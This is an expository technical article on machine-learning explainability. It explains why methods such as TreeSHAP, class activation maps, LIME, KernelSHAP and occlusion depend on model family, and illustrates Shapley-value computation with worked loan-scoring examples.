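# Why Explanation Methods Depend on the Type of Model, and the Limits of Explaining a Model After It Is Trained

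## What an explanation method needs from a model

An explanation method shows people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. The field that builds and tests these methods is called interpretability or explainable AI, and most writers use the two names interchangeably. Demand comes largely from places such as hospitals, lenders and parole boards, where a wrong prediction hurts someone. Researchers have developed many methods, and many of these are advertised as general. Most are less general than they look, because each relies on certain properties of the model, and these properties differ a good deal between models.

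### Trained models and their families

A trained model is a function that nobody wrote by hand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes the usual process, in which a learning algorithm takes many examples, each an input paired with the right output, and returns a model that predicts the output for new inputs. The model picks up whatever correlates with the answer. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of training pictures, an image classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball. It will still score well on test pictures from the same collection, so its accuracy won't reveal the problem. Developers often can't spot the problem any more easily than anyone else. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its language models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us".

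The function's internal structure depends on the model's family. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An additive model instead passes each input (or pair of inputs) through its own curve before adding. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and returns the value stored at the leaf it reaches. Combining hundreds or thousands of trees into an ensemble usually improves accuracy. A random forest averages its trees, while gradient boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

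Neural networks pass the input through many layers that multiply it by learned weights, with a non-linear step between layers. Convolutional networks, designed for images, slide small filters across the picture, so each layer produces a stack of maps that keep the picture's layout. Transformers, the design behind current language models, split the input into pieces called tokens. At every layer, each token draws on the others in proportions called attention weights, which the network recomputes for each input.

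The newest family of models in this reference is the tabular foundation model, a transformer pretrained to make predictions on tables it has never seen. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes one in three sizes, from 27 to 214 million parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), trained entirely on artificial tables. Given a real table, it uses the rows with known answers as context and predicts the remaining rows in a single pass, without being fitted to that table. Gradient-boosted trees were the strongest predictors on such data for two decades, but Qu and colleagues report that the best tabular foundation models now rank well ahead of tuned and ensembled boosted trees on TabArena and BeyondArena, two broad benchmarks of real datasets.

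This has drawbacks as well as benefits for anyone who needs explanations. Boosted trees are unusually easy to explain in one important respect, because exact attributions can be computed quickly from their branches, and the new models have no branches. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of an early model of this kind, warns that these models are beginning to replace more transparent pipelines while researchers still understand very little about how they compute. The new models also shift computation from training to prediction. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that every prediction passes over the whole context, and that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of context rows. This slows explanation methods that query the model thousands of times, although some designs, including the one from Qu and colleagues,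 reduce the repeated computation by storing the context's intermediate results.

### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. In an inherently interpretable model, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the output, as when the path through a small decision tree is also the reason for its answer. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using such models wherever the stakes are high, and characterises them by a constraint on their form, such as sparsity, additivity or a rule that the output may only rise as some input rises. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, requires the interpretable parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The parts must also mean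 something to a person, since changing almost any neuron in an ordinary network changes its output too.

Model-specific methods use a model's internal structure, while model-agnostic methods use only its inputs and outputs. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between them. Model-specific methods are precise and need little computation, but they do not transfer easily from one model family to another. Model-agnostic methods work with any model, but they need more computation and may be less faithful to the model.

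Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular applicant. A global explanation covers the whole model, such as which inputs matter most across all applicants. Many local and global methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input or internal part contributed to the output. A heat map over a picture or sentence shows these scores as colours. In principle a method can combine any stage, type and scope, but some combinations are more common in practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 100 studies of models that analyse tissue images and found that most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

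Lipton draws the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation by the question each one answers. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else the model can tell its user, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism at all. He then splits transparency by level:

- Simulatability applies to the entire model. A person could take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.
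- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, and nobody has such a guarantee for deep networks.

A model can meet one of these levels and fail another, so it is too simple to call linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails simulatability, and a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability is also fragile, because a weight can change with the choice of inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

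A single calculation can also blur the boundary between built-in and post-hoc explanations. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretability, Molnar points out that multiplying each input of a linear model by its weight and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the inputs' Shapley values. (A Shapley value is an input's average effect on the output over all the orders in which one could reveal the inputs.) For a general black box, computing the same values exactly can be infeasible, because the number of combinations to work through grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

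### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model produces its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with an imaginary system that highlights the supposedly important words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's computation. Therefore, neither asking users whether they like an explanation nor measuring whether it helps them can establish that it is faithful.

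Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Rudin observes that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler account must be wrong somewhere. Rudin takes this as a reason to abandon post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg start from much the same premise but ask only for a way to say when a method is faithful enough for a given task, model or region of inputs. They also argue that inherently interpretable models should be tested, because calling a model interpretable is a claim that could be wrong. They cite attention as a warning, since researchers had treated it as inherently interpretable until several experiments cast doubt on that.

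### Three points at which explanation can enter

Someone can compute an explanation on a finished model as it is, or first change the model's structure or train it further and then explain the changed version. A designer can also build explanation into a model before training starts.

A class activation map shows which regions of a picture raised the score of a given class. It requires a network whose last spatial maps go through a simple average and then straight to the output. Some convolutional networks were built this way, partly because it saves parameters and helps prevent overfitting. For other networks, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced the final layers with this ending and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. The share of pictures that the network VGGnet misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For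 AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, later produced similar maps from unaltered convolutional networks by using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network. Because this method doesn't change the model, it doesn't reduce accuracy.

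The least familiar approach is a middle route that keeps an ordinary architecture but changes how the model is trained. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that both established approaches have fallen short. Proofs and experiments keep casting doubt on the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations, and supposedly interpretable networks often have one readable component surrounded by opaque ones. One alternative the paper proposes is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. A common way to check an attribution is to delete the words it ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes, but a model that has never seen incomplete sentences may change its answer just because words are missing. The extra training lets the check test the attribution as intended. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals are at an early stage.

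*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building explanation into a model from the start. It attributes the weakness of post-hoc methods to standard training, which optimises for prediction and does nothing to create variables that both explain the output and drive it, so a finished model contains such variables only by chance.

### Methods and the properties they rely on

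Even post-hoc methods considered general work only under certain conditions. Madsen and colleagues mention some common ones: a method may need the model to be differentiable, its training data to be known, or its inputs to be tokens. A tree ensemble fails the first condition because its output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Other methods require more of the model. The fast algorithm for Shapley values in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) takes polynomial rather than exponential time only because it follows branches down to leaves. Relevance propagation, introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), passes the output score backwards through the model and needs a rule for every kind of layer.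 *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) recounts how attention and residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) each needed new rules. It instead proposes rules for 47 elementary operations, which covered nearly all the computation in 15 quite different architectures. Relevance propagation is not limited to neural networks, and *What is relevant in a text document?* describes its use on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, working from word counts.

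Surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate a complex one, need the least from the model they explain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, consider this the main advantage of surrogates, since a team can swap the underlying model and keep the same style of explanation. They also admit that explanations of neighbouring predictions may contradict one another, and that a black box may be unacceptable where the law requires an exact explanation.

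| Method | Property it relies on | Families that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based Shapley values | Branches that split on one input at a time and end in leaves with stored values | Decision trees, random forests, boosted trees |
| Class activation maps | Spatial maps averaged just before the output | Convolutional networks with that ending; others only after alteration |
| Attention weights | Mixing proportions that the model computes on its way to each output | Transformers, including tabular foundation models; some older recurrent networks |
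| Relevance propagation | A layered computation with a backward rule for each layer or operation | Neural networks whose layers have rules; support vector machines on word counts |
| Sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many) | Internal activity that a researcher can record as vectors, in bulk | Neural networks, in practice mostly transformer language models |
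| Surrogates | Freedom to query the model many times on altered inputs | All families |

Work on explanations defined in formal logic suggests that the pattern in the table comes partly from the models themselves, and that a cleverer method would not escape it. One such explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, under this same definition, algorithms can find such a set in polynomial time for several families of classifier, while finding even one is computationally hard for other families.

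When a model lacks the property in the middle column, the method sometimes cannot be applied. An unaltered AlexNet, for example, has no weights running directly from its final maps to its classes, so there is no class activation map to draw. Sometimes the answer exists but takes too much computation to find, as with exact Shapley values for a large model that has no branches to exploit. The most trouble comes when the method runs anyway and returns a tidy picture. Madsen and colleagues describe this problem in older language models that joined attention to a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. The attention weights in these models attach to intermediate states in which the network has already mixed the words together, so weights printed over the sentence look like a ranking of its words but may not be one.

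## Shapley values: how the model family decides whether they can be computed

Shapley values are a good test of how far an explanation method depends on the model, because their definition is the same for every model and only the work of computing them changes. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the extra profit they bring, averaged over the groups of coworkers they could join. When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the model's inputs take the place of the employees and its output takes the place of the profit.

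### The formula and the meaning of "missing"

Write N for the set of n inputs, and v(S) for the output when the model knows only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the change from revealing input i to a model that already knows the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

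- The credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Two inputs with the same effect in every situation get the same credit.
- An input that never changes v gets zero.
- If v is a sum of two functions, its credits are the sums of their credits.

The formula has a term for every subset of the other inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and 100 inputs have about 10³⁰.

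A model does not come with a v(S), though. A bank's model expects a complete application form and has no output for a form without an income on it. Somebody has to decide what "missing" means, and there are three common choices:

- **Baseline:** fill the gaps with values from one fixed reference input.
- **Interventional** (or marginal): fill the gaps from a randomly drawn row of data, whatever the known values are, and average the output over many such rows.
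- **Conditional:** average the output only over cases that agree with the known values.

### A worked example

Suppose a decision tree scores loan applicants. It returns 0.9 for a high income with no past default, 0.4 for a high income with a past default, and 0.2 for a low income with or without one. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have no past default, and the two inputs are independent. We want to explain the score of 0.9 for an applicant with a high income and no past default.

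With nothing known, the expected output is the mean, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.425. Knowing only the high income gives 0.65, halfway between 0.9 and 0.4. Knowing only the clean record gives 0.55, halfway between 0.9 and 0.2. There are two orders in which to reveal the inputs:

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then record | 0.65 − 0.425 = 0.225 | 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25 |
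| Record, then income | 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.55 − 0.425 = 0.125 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2875 | 0.1875 |

The two credits sum to 0.475, which is the gap between this applicant's 0.9 and the mean of 0.425.

The averaging matters because without it, a feature's credit can depend on where the tree tests it. An older method for trees, the Saabas method, follows the applicant's path once and credits each split with the change in expected output there. The first row of the table shows the result, which ranks the clean record above income only because the tree tests the record last. Lundberg and colleagues give an example with two trees that score illness from fever and cough. The second tree adds extra points for a cough, yet the Saabas credit for cough is lower because that tree tests cough first, which can't happen with Shapley values.

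### When the choice of variant changes the answer

The interventional and conditional versions give the same credits when the inputs are independent, so the example didn't require choosing between them. The credits change if the applicant is compared with a single baseline person. If that person has a low income and a default, the credits are 0.45 for income and 0.25 for the record. If the person has a low income and a clean record, the credit is 0.7 for income and 0 for the record, because the applicant's record is also clean. With a baseline of all zeros, the credits can also depend on how an input is coded. Chen and colleagues show a linear model in which the credit for a man's sex is 0 if the data use 0 for men and −10 if they use 0 for women.

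The two versions can give different values when the loan inputs are correlated. In this example, 40% of applicants have a high income and a clean record, 40% have a low income and a default, and each of the two mixed types makes up 10%. The mean output is now 0.5, which leaves 0.4 to divide between the inputs. The interventional version gives income 0.25 and the record 0.15. The conditional version gives income 0.22 and the record 0.18, because a clean record is now evidence of a high income and so receives some of income's credit.

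This sharing can even credit an input that the model never uses. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) construct a model that squares one input and ignores another, yet on their data the two inputs get equal conditional credit. They found the same problem with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, where the conditional version also credited the other seven. Someone checking whether a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Conditional values are also unreliable with continuous data. If each of a person's measurements is unique in the dataset, knowing any one of them identifies that person's row, and all inputs get equal credit whatever the model does.

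The interventional version avoids this by running the model on invented combinations of feature values, some of which may never occur in reality. Researchers have not settled which defect is worse. Sundararajan and Najmi argue for baselines, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) treats the conditional version as standard.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the subsets

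Lundberg and colleagues start from a slow procedure that finds v(S) by working down from the root of the tree. Where a split tests a known input, the procedure follows the applicant's branch. Where a split tests a missing input, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Each run gives only one v(S), so the procedure has to run 2ⁿ times.

TreeSHAP, their fast algorithm, works leaf by leaf instead. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, lay out the arithmetic behind it. Each leaf's contribution to v(S) is a product: the value stored at the leaf, times one factor for each input on the path to it. A missing input's factor is the share of training rows that took the branch. A known input's factor is 1 if the applicant satisfies the test and 0 otherwise. For the loan tree with independent inputs, this gives:

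| Leaf | Nothing known | Income known | Record known | Both known | Credit to income | Credit to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (high, clean) | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| 0.4 (high, default) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.2 (low) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.2875 | 0.1875 |

Much of the saving comes from ignoring inputs that are not on a leaf's path, because they can't change that leaf's contribution. The record, for example, can be ignored for the low-income leaf. In a tree of depth 10, no leaf involves more than ten inputs, even if the dataset has a hundred.

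The rest of the saving comes from the weights in Shapley's formula, which depend only on the size of a subset. The algorithm therefore needs one total for each size, and it can build these totals by multiplying in one input at a time. Each input on the path either stays out of a subset or joins it and makes it one larger, so adding an input means updating a short list of totals. This is polynomial multiplication. For the 0.9 leaf, 0.9(0.5 + y)(0.5 + y) = 0.225 + 0.9y + 0.9y², and the coefficient of each power of y is the total over all subsets of that size. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) identifies this as the key idea in Linear TreeSHAP, a later and faster version. To calculate one input's credit, TreeSHAP removes that input's factor from the product, weights the remaining totals by size, and multiplies by the difference between the input's known and missing factors.

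An input's credit for an ensemble is the sum of its credits for the individual trees, by the last of Shapley's four properties. For T trees with at most L leaves each and depth D, the computing time grows as TLD² rather than TL2ⁿ. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

Very deep trees still cause problems for TreeSHAP. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tested ensembles for classifying text, some with trees of depth 100, and TreeSHAP took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per prediction. Rounding errors also build up, and on the deepest models that Wettenstein and colleagues tried, TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. Their method replaces the running totals with an average. For each input, it calculates the expected effect of revealing that input when each of the others is known with probability p, then averages over p from 0 to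 1. Eight values of p were enough for full machine precision. On twelve benchmark models, it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, has adopted it.

All these algorithms are exact, but using the branch weights defines "missing" in a third way, called path-dependent, which matches neither the interventional nor the conditional definition when inputs correlate. In the example of the correlated applicants, if the tree tests income first, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives income 0.325 and the record 0.075. If the tree is rearranged to test the record first, with the same output for every applicant, income gets 0.145 and the record 0.255, so the bank's main reason for approving the loan switches from income to the record.

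Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and say that the path-dependent version remains the most popular because it is fast. TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, which uses a reference dataset and depends only on the tree's outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions differ whenever inputs correlate, so anyone reporting TreeSHAP values should say which version produced them.

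### Additive models need even less

The shortcut that Molnar gives for linear models works for any additive model, f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ). Under the interventional version, revealing input i leaves every other term as it was, so those terms cancel in the square bracket of Shapley's formula. Only the input's own term changes, from its mean to its actual value. The change is the same in every order, so there is nothing to average:

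$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i]$$

If a clean record is worth 30 points on a scorecard and the average applicant gets 22 points for their record, the credit for a clean record is 8. For a term that depends on two inputs, the calculation needs four values of v, as in the loan example, and only those two inputs get credit from the term. The loan tree isn't additive in single inputs, since a clean record adds 0.5 for high earners and nothing for low earners. The shortcut fails for conditional values when inputs correlate, because revealing one input changes what we expect the others to be.

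### As hard as finding the average

Trees and additive models also both have an average output that is easy to compute. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when inputs are independent, a fast way to compute any function's average output gives a fast way to compute its Shapley values, and vice versa. (SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to models.)

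Computing the mean output from the Shapley values is the easier direction. The values sum to the model's output minus the mean, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the mean.

For the other half, the difficulty is again to find the total of v(S) over all subsets of each size without listing them. The proof does this by tilting the odds, and the simplest case has yes-or-no inputs. Choose a number z above zero, and raise each input's probability p of having the applicant's value to (p + z)/(1 + z). Write E_z[f] for the mean output under the tilted odds, and v_k for the total over subsets of size k. Then

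$$(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[f]=v_0+v_1z+v_2z^2+\dots+v_nz^n$$

Each choice of z gives one equation, so n + 1 choices are enough to solve for all the totals. Solving for them twice, once with the input of interest set to the applicant's value and once with it set to the alternative, gives that input's credit.

We can check this on the loan tree. If income is fixed at high, only the record is free. With z = 1, the probability of a clean record rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the mean output becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775. Doubling this gives 1.55, which equals 0.65 (record missing) plus 0.9 (record known).

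The theorem divides model families by how hard their mean is to compute. A tree's mean is the sum of its leaf values, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. A linear model's mean is its output when each input is set to its mean. Random forests and boosted trees are sums of trees, so their means are also easy to compute. The mean is hard to compute for neural networks with sigmoid units (which squeeze a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve) and, surprisingly, for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use. Logistic regression consists of a single weighted sum and one such curve, which turns the sum into a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing its mean is at least as hard as a notoriously difficult counting problem, even when the inputs are uniform and independent.

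However, the sum inside a logistic regression, known as the log-odds, is a linear model, so its Shapley values follow directly from the additive rule. Exact Shapley values for the same classifier are therefore trivial to compute for the log-odds but intractable for the probability.

### Results for each family

Real inputs are seldom independent. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out the difficulty for each variant separately. When the distribution of inputs is simply a dataset, their results and those of Van den Broeck and colleagues come to this:

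| Model family | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, linear regression, and tree ensembles that add or average scores | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote for a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most of the "hard" entries are NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, and a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think none exists. "Hard" describes the worst case as problems grow, so some large networks may still be easy, and a network with ten inputs has only 1,024 subsets, which a laptop can list. It also refers to computing exact answers.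 Sampling subsets can still give estimates, with random error.

The table's last column is also relevant to TreeSHAP, whose path-dependent weights began as an estimate of the conditional version. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no correction could make the algorithm exact for that version and keep it fast, unless the problems thought to be hard can in fact be solved quickly.

The gap between the two kinds of tree ensemble is perhaps the most useful result in practice. Marzouk and colleagues show that voting makes the problem hard by encoding a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in an ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of yes-or-no variables meets all m conditions in a list. The ensemble has one tree per condition, which votes yes if its condition holds and an extra "switch" input is on, plus m − 1 trees that always vote no. The ensemble therefore outputs yes only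 if all m condition trees vote yes. The input to be explained has every variable and the switch set to 1, and the baseline is all zeros. Each subset of known variables then gives one possible assignment, with those variables set to 1 and the rest set to 0. Turning on the switch changes the output only for assignments that solve the puzzle. The switch's Shapley value is thus above zero exactly when a solution exists, so a fast way to compute it would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

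The same trees would be easy to explain if they averaged their scores, because we could then compute the credits tree by tree. A team with a random forest can therefore get exact credits for the average score but not, in general, for the final yes-or-no decision.

For neural networks, width seems to be a bigger obstacle than depth. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025). Computing interventional values for these networks is hard even with a single hidden layer. But if the width stays below a fixed limit, the computation takes polynomial time at any depth, because a narrow network can be rewritten as a chain of small arrays and processed link by link. This is of little direct help with practical networks, whose layers are often hundreds or thousands of units wide. The same rewriting works for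 trees and linear models, and it shows that many processors working in parallel could compute their values much faster still.

Exact methods also exist for some less common families. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists algorithms for product-kernel models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks.

### Tabular foundation models

With a tabular foundation model, one can instead leave an input out by deleting its column from the context and from the row being explained, then running the model again. An ordinary model would have to be retrained for every subset. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) implements this idea for an early tabular foundation model and calls it "exact retraining". Each v(S) is exact, but the Shapley values are still estimates, because the software samples from the 2ⁿ subsets.

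Whether rerunning the model saves computation depends on how many predictions need explaining. Each rerun processes the context again, which takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the context's size. The interventional alternative keeps one context and runs many filled-in copies of each row through it. Rundel and colleagues calculate that rerunning takes less computation when there are about as many rows to explain as rows of context. For a single applicant and 1,000 rows of context, their formulas imply that rerunning takes more, about a million steps per subset compared with about 100,000 for 100 filled-in copies.

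Deleting a column also means that the credits measure how well the model performs without the column, rather than how it uses the column when it is present. If two columns carry the same information, deleting one may not affect performance.

Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN to explain other models. The conditional v(S) is the best estimate of a model's output from the inputs in S alone, so computing it is a regression problem. The established approach trains a new regression for every subset, while TabPFN only needs the subset's columns as context. On a dataset with eight measurements of abalone, a shellfish, TabPFN beat the best earlier method by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though it ran on a graphics chip, so the times aren't strictly comparable. The number of subsets still limits the method. A dataset with 14 inputs has 16,384 subsets and took about three days.

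Olsen and Christensen also tried a shortcut that takes less computation, in which they left the context complete and only marked inputs as missing in the row to predict. The error score on seven of the abalone measurements rose from about 1.1 to more than 5. They suspect that TabPFN saw too few entirely empty columns in its training.

The family of the model being explained matters here too. TabPFN did best when that model's output changed smoothly. On a wine dataset where the model was a random forest, TabPFN's best error score was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forest regressions.

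Other recent work trains a network to produce the attributions directly. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds Shapley value regression into the architecture, so the model outputs attributions along with its predictions. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions without access to the model it explains. These approaches skip the sum over subsets, but their output is a learned estimate, without the guarantee of exactness that TreeSHAP gets from a tree's branches.

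## Methods that use only inputs and outputs

People can explain a model by experiment even when it has no branches or separate terms to examine. They change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. This works on a neural network, a random forest or a model behind a company's web interface, because it requires only the ability to submit inputs and get predictions.

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, point out that explaining a finished model separates the choice of model from the task of explanation, so a team can pick whichever model predicts best and compare explanations of different models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared explanations of two classifiers that sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier with the higher test score got 94% of unseen messages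 right, but it was the worse of the two, and only the explanations made this easy to see. The explanation of one of its predictions highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' own tool is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It explains one prediction by fitting a surrogate around it:

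1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. Select a few parts and fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

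With 5,000 copies, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

None of these steps depends on the type of model, but someone has to choose the parts, what replaces a missing part, the distance and the width. Each choice limits what LIME can find. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, switching patches on and off won't reveal this, because the tint is in every patch.

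The width determines how large a neighbourhood the linear model has to fit. Take f(x) = x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3. Add a random amount e to x, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and fit a straight line to the results. The function expands to 1 + 3e + 3e² + e³, and the fitted slope is the average of e·f divided by the average of e². For a bell curve, the odd powers of e average zero, e² averages s² and e⁴ averages 3s⁴, so

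$$\text{slope}=\frac{3s^2+3s^4}{s^2}=3(1+s^2)$$

The slope is 3.03 at s = 0.1 and 6 at s = 1, and each line is the best fit for its neighbourhood. At x = 1, the case to be explained, the function is 1 but the wide line gives 4, which is a large error. At x = 2, where the function is 8, the wide line is closer, giving 10 while the narrow line gives 4.06.

Real models show the same sensitivity. *s-LIME* (2022) used LIME on a random forest trained on a dataset of wines. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the inputs, and lowering it to 0.1 gave every input a score of zero. The scores were probably zero because LIME's parts are either on or off, so even a copy that differs from the original in only one part is at distance 1. At width 0.1, that copy's weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰. The fit then depends almost entirely on the original, and any penalty on large coefficients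 pulls them to zero.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that even the sign of a coefficient can change with the width, so an input may count for a prediction at one width and against it at another. It recommends large widths, which avoid the vanishing coefficients but make the explanation less local. For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true gradient, although poor settings can still make LIME miss important inputs.

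### KernelSHAP and occlusion

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's settings were heuristic. They worked out which weights would make the surrogate's coefficients equal the Shapley values. For a copy that keeps the inputs in S, out of n, the weight is

$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With ten inputs, a copy that keeps or loses one input has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the complete input and the empty one, so the surrogate must match the model on both. KernelSHAP samples subsets, runs the model on each and solves this weighted regression.

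We can check this on the loan tree with independent inputs. The output was 0.425 with nothing known, 0.65 with only the high income known, 0.55 with only the clean record known, and 0.9 with both known. The surrogate must rise from 0.425 to 0.9, so the credits must sum to 0.475. On its own, income raises the output by 0.225 and the record raises it by 0.125, which together fall 0.125 short of that sum. Least squares splits the shortfall equally, so income gets 0.2875 and the record gets 0.1875, which are the exact Shapley values.

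With many inputs, KernelSHAP can only estimate these values. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at 15 or 20 inputs for most models. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the regression used its samples well, giving much more accurate estimates than averaging over randomly chosen orders when the model was a decision tree with ten inputs. KernelSHAP also needs a definition of "missing". Lundberg and Lee use the conditional definition, but their practical shortcut assumes independent inputs, which turns it into the interventional definition.

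Occlusion is a simpler method that removes one input at a time from the complete case and records how far the output falls, so n inputs need only n + 1 runs. On the loan tree, removing income lowers the score by 0.35 and removing the record lowers it by 0.25. These add up to 0.60, more than the 0.475 available, because both drops include the extra score for having both advantages. Occlusion gives too little credit when one input can substitute for another. If either of two smoke detectors can set off an alarm and both have detected smoke, the alarm still sounds when either one is removed, so both get zero.

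| Method | Income | Clean record | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| LIME's weights, width 1 | 0.316 | 0.216 | 0.533 |
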